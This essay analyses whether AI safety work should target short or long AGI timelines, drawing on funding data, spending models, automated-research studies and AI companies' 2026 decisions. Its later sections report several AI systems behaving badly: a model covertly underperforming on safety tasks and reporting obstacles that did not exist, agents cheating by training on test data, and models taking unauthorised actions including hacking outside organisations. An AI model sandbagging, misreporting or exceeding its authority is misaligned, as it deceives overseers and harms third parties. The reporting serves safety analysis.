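Safety organisations employed the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time people in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. That was up from about 400 in 2022, an average growth of 40% a year. The counts leave out several Chinese groups and many academics whose work bears on safety, but include some institutes whose staff mostly study other subjects. Training fellowships were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025.

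Funding has grown even faster. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, whose giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another.

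Governments spend much less. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that it is the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and that its American equivalent gets $10 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million.

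Shareholders in AI companies may soon give far more than all of these. Anthropic's stock market debut valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets from Anthropic and OpenAI together. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion a year across all causes. If a tenth of that giving went to AI safety, it would be about twice the 2026 total.

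The crowding argument doesn't require spending to triple every year until 2045. Suppose spending triples each year through 2027 and then stays level. Total spending by the end of 2027 would equal one and a half years at the 2027 rate. By the end of 2035 the total would equal nine and a half such years, or 6.3 times as much, and by the end of 2045 it would be 13 times as much. The more important uncertainty is whether early research will stay relevant. If transformative AI arrives in 2045 and comes from methods unlike today's, much of the research funded in 2026 will be of little use for making it safe, and these totals will overstate how crowded safety work is in long timelines.

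### What the totals miss

Safety researchers in 2035 will know far more about the systems they are trying to make safe, so an hour of their work may be worth several hours now. This favours long timelines only for people who learn faster than the rest of the field. If everybody becomes three times as productive, the effective total triples and each person's share stays the same. An hour spent now on the problems of 2035 loses value, because better-informed work will later outweigh it. But a student who can do almost nothing useful by the end of 2027 and a full researcher's work by 2035 may gain more from the extra years than crowding takes away. This uneven learning also affects which work people should postpone.

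Taylor and MacAskill treat the community's growth as a reason to expect more risk reduction on longer timelines, and the number of other people working on safety as a reason to expect less. Both can be true because a larger community can remove more risk in total while each member removes less. A funder whose investments grow as fast as the field keeps the same share of the total.

The growth projections also leave out the possibility of a slump. If AI takes until 2045, one likely reason is that progress disappointed people, which would shrink the safety field along with the industry. Taylor and MacAskill mention the risks that the movement fizzles out, changes its values or loses its money, and would account for them by assuming slower growth. The movement's money now depends heavily on the companies it worries about. Canelakes (2026), in *Voluntary, revocable*, points out that Anthropic's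 founders can withdraw their pledge and that the value of the company's giving depends on its share price. The technology news site TNW describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Cotton-Barratt's worry about looking silly also applies, since a community that had spent years warning about 2027 might find few listeners in 2035.

A slump matters more than its probability suggests, because an extra hour is worth most when few other people are working. Suppose there is a 75% chance that total effort by 2045 is 20 times that of 2027, and a 25% chance that a slump leaves it only twice as large. The average total is 15.5 times as large, but the average value of an extra hour is 0.75 × 1/20 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.16 of its value in 2027, as if the total were only about 6 times as large. Slumps account for 77% of that value. Cotton-Barratt made the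 same point in saying that the formula needs the expected value of 1/r, not of r. Crowding still favours short timelines in this example, but by a factor of about 6 instead of 15.5, and people preparing for 2045 should mostly prepare for a small field.

Headcounts are also a crude measure of crowding because people are not interchangeable. A thousand new graduates cannot replace a senior researcher who can set a direction for a team, or an official whom ministers already trust. The crowding argument is therefore weaker for people already in such positions. If they keep those positions, newcomers in later years would dilute their contribution less than the totals imply. The argument is also weaker for newcomers on short timelines, because safety organisations already turn away many junior applicants for lack of senior people to supervise them. If the field had 200 senior researchers who could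 each take on five newcomers, 1,250 of 2,250 new graduates would have nobody to guide them. One more graduate would then add very little by the end of 2027, even in a small field.

Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anybody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by Coefficient Giving's AI team, supports them. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions into the field within several years, but very few people were qualified to find and check projects for them, and only about 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing this work. The team expected one new grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in the first year, and warned that without enough grantmakers the money would usually go unspent for another year.

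A commenter who had allocated grants for another funder disagreed, naming five established organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The team replied that some of these groups wanted money from other sources, some of their extra projects were not good enough, and nobody had had time to examine the rest. Either way, a shortage of about $50 million is tiny compared with tens of billions of dollars.

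Spending since then shows that the limit can move quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and approved one $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. It also encouraged researchers to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, which use more money without adding many staff. It still named staff time as its main constraint. Much of the money it committed will pay for work after 2027. More than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. The recipient of a donation made then would have less than a year to hire people and finish work before the short-timeline deadline.

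## Which work can wait and which cannot

A donation that comes too late for the 2027 deadline can still be in time for 2035 or 2045. The deferral argument for concentrating on short timelines rests on this difference. Work for an early deadline has to happen now, while work for a late one can usually wait until more people are available and they know more about the systems they are preparing for. So even someone who thinks a late arrival is more likely may do best to spend the next year or two preparing for an early one.

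Expecting transformative AI too late is also a worse mistake than expecting it too early. People who prepare for 2027 lose some time if nothing has happened by 2028, but they can then prepare for later dates, while those who prepare for 2040 cannot go back if it arrives in 2027. The real deadline may come even before transformative AI exists, because companies and governments may have decided what to do by then.

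A toy case from 2023 shows how far the argument can go. Suppose only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and they think AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If they split evenly between the two cases for the first decade, each case gets 2,500 person-years of work. If AI doesn't arrive in 2033, all 500 then work on the 2043 case, bringing its total to 7,500. To give the two cases equal totals, in line with the equal odds, all 500 have to work on the 2033 case for the whole first decade.

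If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, the best plan is to divide effort between the two dates in proportion to their probabilities. Another person-year aimed at a date is then worth the date's probability divided by the total effort it will receive, and the proportional split makes this value equal for both dates. If the chance of 2033 were only 25%, the group should still put 250 of its 500 people on it for the first decade, so that 2033 gets 2,500 of the 10,000 person-years. If the field tripled after 2033, a 25% chance would be enough to put everyone on the early date for that decade.

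The conclusion is more extreme for the short and long reference cases. The 1,000 people in the crowding example have 1,000 person-years before the end of 2027 and 18,000 after that. By the same reasoning, everyone should spend 2027 on the early case if its probability is above about 5% (1,000 / 19,000). But the field has already done much work on early arrival, which lowers the value of doing more. If that work comes to 9,000 person-years, and a tenth of it would still be useful in 2045, the threshold rises to about 35%.

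The toy case also assumes that a person-year spent on 2043 does the same good in 2030 as in 2040, which is false of recruitment, for example. If each person-year of recruiting in the first decade adds three person-years of work in the second, and the odds are equal, the best plan puts about a third of the 500 people on recruiting and the rest on 2033. The recruiting share grows as recruiting becomes more productive, but with equal odds it never passes half.

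### Ord's five effects

Toby Ord gave one reason to wait and four reasons to start early in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an effective altruism research group.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful. Cotton-Barratt later built this into the direct-work model. A person who spent the decade from 2014 trying to make self-improving AI safer might learn at the end that another risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy would have achieved more. That person could have worked later, with better information. By 2023 many safety researchers thought that most early alignment work was unlikely to be useful, largely because nobody had known what advanced AI systems would be like.

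Course setting means finding out that the community is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. The sooner this happens, the fewer years are wasted. Self-improvement means building lasting capacity that needs little upkeep, such as education, better management or political influence. People who do this early have longer to use what they gain. Growth means using work now to get more work later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well bring in a hundred hours later, until the movement ran out of people who were easy to reach. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

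Serial depth applies to work whose stages have to happen in order, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Adding people at the last minute does little to speed it up. Ord was least certain of this effect because the business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on the field's growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. The value of growing the field depends on how much time is left. If a recruit's contribution grows in proportion to the field, and the field grows by 25% a year (the top of the range that Taylor and MacAskill use), the contribution reaches ten times its original size after about ten years and a hundred times after about 21. By the end of 2027, it would have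 grown by only a quarter.

When Ord wrote the essay, the median estimate for human-level AI in one expert survey was 2040, about 25 years away. In 2026, his own median is 2038, 12 years away. The shorter timeline weakens the case for waiting, since today's research is less likely to concern the wrong kind of system. It also weakens the case for recruitment, which has less time to compound.

The table sorts some actual kinds of safety work by the effect that matters most for their timing.

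| Work | Main effect | Cost of starting late |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring techniques for today's models | Nearsightedness | High if AI arrives in 2027; low if it arrives in 2045 with different designs |
| Forecasting and comparing risks | Course setting | People spend longer on the wrong problems |
| Doctorates and government careers | Self-improvement | Fewer years in a senior position before AI arrives |
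| Recruiting students; building a Chinese safety community | Growth | A smaller field in every later year |
| International inspection of AI development | Serial depth | Each step delays the next: technical methods, trust between governments, a treaty, trained inspectors |
| Mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason | Serial depth and nearsightedness, pulling opposite ways | High if the theory is on the right track; otherwise none |

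A project can belong in more than one row. Ord allowed that the community might need some specialist research early, to find out whether a risk was credible, to earn academic respect or to give donors and recruits something concrete. Such research would be useful mainly for its effects on direction and growth, even if later work replaced its results. Training a student on today's models may work the same way, since the student will keep the skill after the models are obsolete.

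The forum where Ord's essay also appeared promoted it again in 2026 and asked readers whether the community should have put more into building funding, power and numbers since 2014. One reader replied that people and money had several times moved out of promising efforts to grow the movement. Another based their answer on the view that people with short timelines dominate the discussion more than their arguments merit. Those replies are anecdotes, but they suggest that applying the deferral argument year after year can go wrong, because people won't start ten-year projects if the deadline always seems two years away.

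### A model of when to spend

Ord asked for quantitative models of these effects. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built one for a single funder who controls all the safety community's money and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. In its simplest form the funder holds money M and spends x a year to build up a stock of research R:

- dM/dt = r·M − x
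- dR/dt = x^η
- U = ∫ p(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(R(t) − R₀))) dt

Here r is the return on savings, and η is below 1, so doubling yearly spending less than doubles the research. The fraction in the last line is the S-shaped curve again, with research in place of effort. R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. U, the overall chance of success, is this fraction multiplied by p(t), the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and added up over all dates. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes U.

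The full version adds a stock of influence over AI developers, I, with its own yearly spending:

- dM/dt = r(t)·M − x_R − x_I
- dR/dt = x_R^η_R · R^α_R + λ_R·R
- dI/dt = x_I^η_I · I^α_I · c(t) + λ_I·I
- S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)
- Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))
- U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−d·t) dt

The exponents α determine whether the next unit of a stock takes less or more spending as the stock grows. The rates λ are how fast each stock decays, and c(t) is the influence that a unit of spending buys, which falls as more groups compete for developers' attention. S is preparedness, which combines research and influence, and ρ determines how well one can replace the other. The discount rate d, 2% a year, accounts for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless.

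These equations correct two slips in the published version. The published formula for Q lacks the "1 /", so the chance of success would exceed 1 and fall as preparedness rose. Cook and Corlouer call it a logistic function, and their simplified version has the correct form. The published influence equation also subtracts λ_I·I although λ_I is negative, so influence would grow even with no spending, but they describe it as fading.

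Cook and Corlouer solved the model numerically for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

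The bottom row shows ranges because the essay gives different figures in different places. In every case, the best spending rate is well above the 3% or less the community was then spending. About half of the spending goes to research and half to influence.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median is 2030, because there is little time to get off the flat bottom of the curve. If the median is 2050, it calls for slower spending, because the funder can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part.

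Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges for nearly all the inputs and looked for a schedule that did well across those ranges. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are close to the bottom of the original 5–35% range, so the higher rates depend on being fairly confident about timelines and difficulty. Cook also warned that the calculation used few samples.

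#### When the model favours an unlikely date

Under the model, a funder who expects AGI soon should usually prepare for that, and only occasionally save for a late arrival instead. Saving is better, for example, when success is very unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of work, other catastrophes are improbable, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success if AGI arrived at once is only 0.1%. The reasoning is the same as the pessimist's on the S-shaped curve, except that the funder's resources must also survive the wait.

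A funder who expects AGI late should still bet on early arrival if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. If both conditions hold, influence will be scarce later however much the funder saves, so spending can achieve most if AGI arrives early. Cook and Corlouer thought this possibility deserved more investigation, since the chance to act on it would not last.

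So a great deal depends on how quickly influence fades. Cook set the rate at 25% a year, a half-life of about 2.8 years, because developers the community has ties with may fall behind and new ones may appear. The 90% range for the half-life is about twelve weeks to 4.6 years. If nobody adds to the stocks of late 2026, Cook's rates give the following amounts at the three reference dates.

| Stock at the end of 2026 = 100 | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
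|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, fading 25% a year | 78 | 11 | 1 |
| Research, fading 3% a year | 97 | 76 | 57 |
| Research, fading 16% a year | 85 | 23 | 4 |
| Money, at Cook's long-run return of 8.5% | 109 | 208 | 471 |

There are two research rows because Cook's 3% annual rate doesn't fit Cook's own guess that 1% to 30% of the 2022 research on language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. A 3% rate would leave 43% of it useful after those 28 years, and it would take a rate of about 16% to leave only 1%.

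Money therefore holds its value best, and influence loses it fastest. This favours saving money for long timelines and buying influence shortly before the community needs it, unless influence will cost far more by then. Cook assumed it would, guessing that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much. If influence costs thirty times as much by 2045 and savings have grown less than fivefold, a funder who waits can buy far less of it.

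#### How the inputs look in 2026

Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about most of the inputs, and sometimes no more than that. Some were soon out of date. The model starts with $4 billion, a share of the estimated $32 billion in the effective altruism community. More than half of that $32 billion was the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt within three weeks of publication. The model assumes that money grows smoothly, with no chance of such a loss or of a windfall like the one Anthropic's shareholders now expect to give away.

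The column that Cook and Corlouer labelled as short also now fits someone with middling timelines. Its median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022, and a median eight years away in late 2026 is 2034, which is Scott Alexander's. The AI Futures Project's timelines are shorter than any Cook and Corlouer tested.

If a tenth of the estimated $370 billion in new philanthropic assets went to AI safety, spending 5–35% of it each year would come to about $1.9 billion to $13 billion. The lower figure is about what the main funders expected to give in 2026. On Cook's guess about diminishing returns in research (η = 0.3), spending the higher amount, about seven times as much, would produce only 1.8 times as much research. Limits on grantmakers' time, which Cook and Corlouer recognised but left out of the equations, would reduce that gain further in the next year or two.

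Cook and Corlouer considered the model's biggest weakness to be that it ignores research by people the funder doesn't pay, which matters most on long timelines. The model also keeps safety research separate from AI progress, so AI systems never help with it. They expected this to make little difference, but four years later it may be the assumption that matters most.

A second model in the same essay comes closer to Ord's distinction. The funder holds a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can convert some of it into things that help at once but soon fade, such as safety measures on current systems or favours asked of policymakers. The funder should convert 5–10% of the stock each year if the median arrival date is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. In every case, conversion peaks after the most likely arrival date, because the stock is still growing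 faster than the chance of an imminent arrival is falling. But the model assumed almost no probability of AGI in its first few years, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that a forecast with substantial probability in those years would call for faster conversion at the start.

### Whether early work carries over

People who focus on short timelines often argue that they lose little if they are wrong, because most work that helps on short timelines also helps on long ones, while work aimed at long timelines rarely helps on short ones. Methods for supervising AI systems, domestic regulation and better governance inside AI companies would all still be useful in 2045. School outreach, a run for political office that begins on a town council, or moving to another country to gain citizenship would do nothing by the end of 2027.

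The second half of the claim is sound, because a project that takes ten years produces almost nothing in one. The first half depends on how much of the value of short-timeline work carries over if AI arrives later. Suppose better monitoring is worth 1 unit if AI arrives in 2027 and a fraction f of that if it arrives in 2045, while building a Chinese community is worth nothing if AI arrives in 2027 and b units if it arrives in 2045. With a 25% chance of the early date, monitoring is the better choice if b is below f + 0.33. The community therefore has to be worth more than 0.43 units in 2045 if a tenth of monitoring's value carries over, and more than 0.63 if 30% does. Carry-over at the rates Cook guessed noticeably raises the value long-term work must have to be the better choice, but by less than the chance of an early arrival does.

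Some safety work keeps its value longer than other work. Techniques tied to the transformer may become worthless, while a general method for checking one system with another may lose little value. Legislation stays in force until repealed, but its definition of AI may become obsolete. A relationship with an executive at a leading company is useful only while the executive stays and the company leads.

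Some long-term work also helps if timelines are short, so the contrast between long-term and short-term work is less sharp than it looks. Money saved for 2045 can go to urgent work in 2027 if grantmakers can place it in time. People with general skills, and officials who trust the safety community, can also turn to whatever problem comes first. Ord singled out such general-purpose resources as least harmed by nearsightedness. But a fund or a reputation that nobody can use within a few months is little help in a fast takeoff.

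Cook and Corlouer estimated the value of being able to switch quickly by adding a "fire alarm" to their model, a clear signal that AGI is six months or a year away. The measure of success rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of the remaining money in six months, and by 56% if the funder could spend 20% in a year. Cook assumed that research done in such a rush would depend very little on the amount of money spent, so a funder who counts on a fire alarm needs the plan and the people in place beforehand.

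### Whether AI systems will finish slow research

The argument for deferring slow research treats it as wasted if AI arrives early. A 2025 essay, *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disagrees, arguing that AI systems able to do research could finish in months a programme that would take people decades. Even a half-finished theory would then be valuable in 2027 as instructions for a capable AI researcher, so people should develop slow lines of research far enough to direct that work well. The essay's best candidates are theories with no near-term use, such as the study of how ideal agents reason and decide.

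Some replies to the essay accept the idea but give it much less weight. One commenter guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on the systems that companies are about to release. A flawed theory could also mislead the AI researchers that inherit it. Another commenter pointed out that companies hold most of the computing power and will use it for research their leaders respect, so a theorist's credibility with those leaders may matter as much as the theory.

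Whether the handover would work can partly be tested, and evidence began to arrive in 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each run had 40 hours on one advanced chip, and the same AI coding agent carried out every experiment so that the scores would reflect judgement and not programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

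The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only about every fifteen months.

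Those tasks had a clear score, which safety research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The test also gave the models a problem to solve, so it did not measure whether they would choose a good one.

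Other 2026 studies found that models are weaker at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with researchers' published papers in the same four areas. The agents could find the directions a field was pursuing but were much worse at turning them into the specific approaches researchers went on to use. Anthropic tested whether models could pick the preferred proposal in 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers would do so 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 narrowly beat chance, and the other leading models did not. Matching human taste is an imperfect test, since an idea better than anything the field is pursuing would also score badly.

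AI agents already do well, though, on safety problems that can be measured reliably. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. The agents spent up to 48 hours proposing, testing and improving training methods. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which the humans had proposed any. Starting from a human researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results.

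The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours to write up an idea and no chance to revise it, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the agents' runs for cheating, such as secretly training on the test data. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

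Many central questions about alignment have no such test, including *scalable oversight*, or how to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such fuzzy tasks are pervasive in alignment research, and that human approval of a result doesn't prove it correct. If AI systems doing this research make the same subtle mistake throughout a large body of work, people may miss it and confidently release a misaligned system. People therefore cannot leave it to these systems to develop better ways of checking research, because they need those methods before they can rely on the systems' results.

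OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a practical example in November 2026. When using it for safety research, OpenAI's researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's findings. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the same work as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

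OpenAI used the same code in both versions of a task and changed only names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study. Excluding open refusals narrowed the gap between them from six percentage points to five. Excluding every run where the model's written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt narrowed it to 0.75. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. The simplest explanation was excessive caution. Much safety research involves things like training a model to evade monitoring, and telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and the gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for its results.

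The lost output itself is a modest problem. An AI workforce that is 40% less productive on safety would still do far more than the few thousand people in the field, if companies gave it enough computing power. Concealment is worse, because a researcher may conclude that a method doesn't work when the model is secretly underperforming. One OpenAI researcher's project on AI sabotage stalled for days with Astra, then went quickly with another model, which revealed the problem. If every available model had underperformed in the same way, the researcher would have had no such comparison.

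These results change which work can wait more in technical research than anywhere else. A project that consists mainly of running experiments against a clear measure can wait even on short timelines, because AI systems will soon do it for a small fraction of the cost. Designing the measures, checking results and deciding which problems matter cannot wait, because AI labour is of little use without them. On a 2027 timeline with a fast takeoff, there may be only a few months in which AI systems are good enough to do the research and still weak enough for people to supervise, so slow theoretical work must be ready for them at the start of that period if it is to benefit. A slow takeoff leaves years, which is time to notice and correct a problem like Astra's.

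Automated researchers would do much less to speed up work that depends on people. They might draft an inspection treaty or a course in AI safety in an afternoon, but governments would still have to negotiate the treaty, and students would still need years to become experts whom officials in Beijing consult.

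## How much influence the safety community has over today's leading AI companies

A safety technique reduces risk only if the builder uses it. Someone who perfects a monitoring method during 2027 still has to persuade the company with the most capable models to run it, perhaps at the price of a slower product. Many people in the safety community think they have a better chance of persuading today's leading companies than whoever is ahead in 2035 or 2045, and they count this as a reason to concentrate on short timelines. Their argument has four premises:

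1. If transformative AI arrives soon, one of a few companies that everybody can already name will build it.
2. People who worry about catastrophe already work in those companies or closely with them.
3. This access changes what the companies do, even when the change is costly.
4. The access fades as the years pass.

An early form of the argument appeared in the 2020 LessWrong discussion that Kokotajlo started. Short timelines looked easier to influence because people had a good idea who would build transformative AI, some members of the safety community worked for those companies, and the companies seemed at least somewhat concerned about safety. With longer timelines, a less sympathetic corporation or a national government might build it instead.

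Two years later, simeon_c (2022) put numbers on these claims in *AGI Timelines in Governance*. If AGI came before 2030, simeon_c saw an 85% chance that it would come from an organisation already trying to build it, and fewer than fifteen companies were doing so. simeon_c was also 75% confident that work on how AI companies govern themselves was more promising if AGI came before 2030 than if it came later. Persuading companies one at a time gets harder as their number grows, and simeon_c thought more than fifty might be competing by 2030.

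Taylor and MacAskill made the 2026 version of this argument in a Forethought research note. They argue that many members of the safety community work at or with the leading companies, and that influence is easier while the field is still small. Companies are therefore more likely to implement new ways of reducing risk and to take seriously unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems can be sentient. Taylor and MacAskill raise the point only for trajectory work, as a reason why the future might be easier to improve on short timelines. It applies just as much to work against takeover, since monitoring methods also need a developer to adopt them.

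An example shows how much depends on the third premise. Suppose a technique would cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if the builder used it. The chance that the builder is a company with close ties to the safety community is 80% on short timelines and 40% on medium ones, and a builder without such ties would use the technique 10% of the time. If companies with ties would use it half the time, the technique reduces risk by an average of 0.42 points on short timelines and 0.26 on medium ones. The reduction is 1.6 times as large on short timelines, which is enough to outweigh Taylor and MacAskill's estimate that success is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines. But if the technique is expensive and companies with ties would use it only 15% of the time, they would behave much like other builders, and the reductions would be 0.14 and 0.12 points, too close for short timelines to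 keep their advantage.

### The companies and the people inside them

The first premise is strongest for the end of 2027, because a newcomer would have only a year to catch up. But the order of the leaders can change quickly. In 2022, simeon_c ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely builders of transformative AI, followed by the American technology giants and then recent start-ups. Anthropic, now one of the leaders, was not named in the ranking. The 85% forecast still looks sound because Anthropic already existed, but a person who had spent four years building relationships only at OpenAI and DeepMind would have none at one of the three companies most likely to matter.

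The best evidence for the second premise came in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so outside groups can reach people near the top of these companies.

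Signing is weak evidence of how worried a person is, though. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was still better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the long list of names to the letter's wording, which separates preparing to slow down from slowing down and avoids spelling out how bad the worst outcomes could be.

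The letter is also evidence against the third premise, since its signatories agreed that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Some of them run the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. If they feel unable to slow their own companies, one more worried employee is unlikely to change that, because persuading more people inside a company does not remove the competition.

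### What the companies gave up in 2026

The companies' public statements changed quickly. In early June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. By late July both companies were welcoming the employees' letter, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to make models more capable at a slower rate. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

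Actions that set a company back are better evidence of the safety community's influence than public agreement. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later estimated that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to the techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could not return to their old jobs until their teams met set security criteria. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI was taking similar measures and that neither company was stopping.

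Safety staff may have had little to do with the summer pause, which followed two incidents, one involving Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had admitted in July that its own models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A company with no safety community around it might also stop to fix its security after its software had attacked outsiders. The incidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* show some sign of a difference between companies. Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test runs, found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and announced it. Google disclosed similar attacks four months after they happened, following questions from the Wall Street Journal. But Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when the subject was already in the news.

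OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is just as ambiguous. Its tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who spoke of a trade-off and said the model had not quite met the bar. The decision came at a bad time commercially, because OpenAI was about to hold its annual conference for software developers and Anthropic launched a new model the same day. But paying customers also dislike a product that misreports its own work, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying system and train it further.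 A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

The clearest case of a company slowing down without an incident forcing it to is Anthropic's delay of its next model. On 30 November, the company's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic did this to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

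*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot check, since only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin the next round. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The site techtrenches.dev, though scornful of the announcement, considers this good evidence that the date really moved, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

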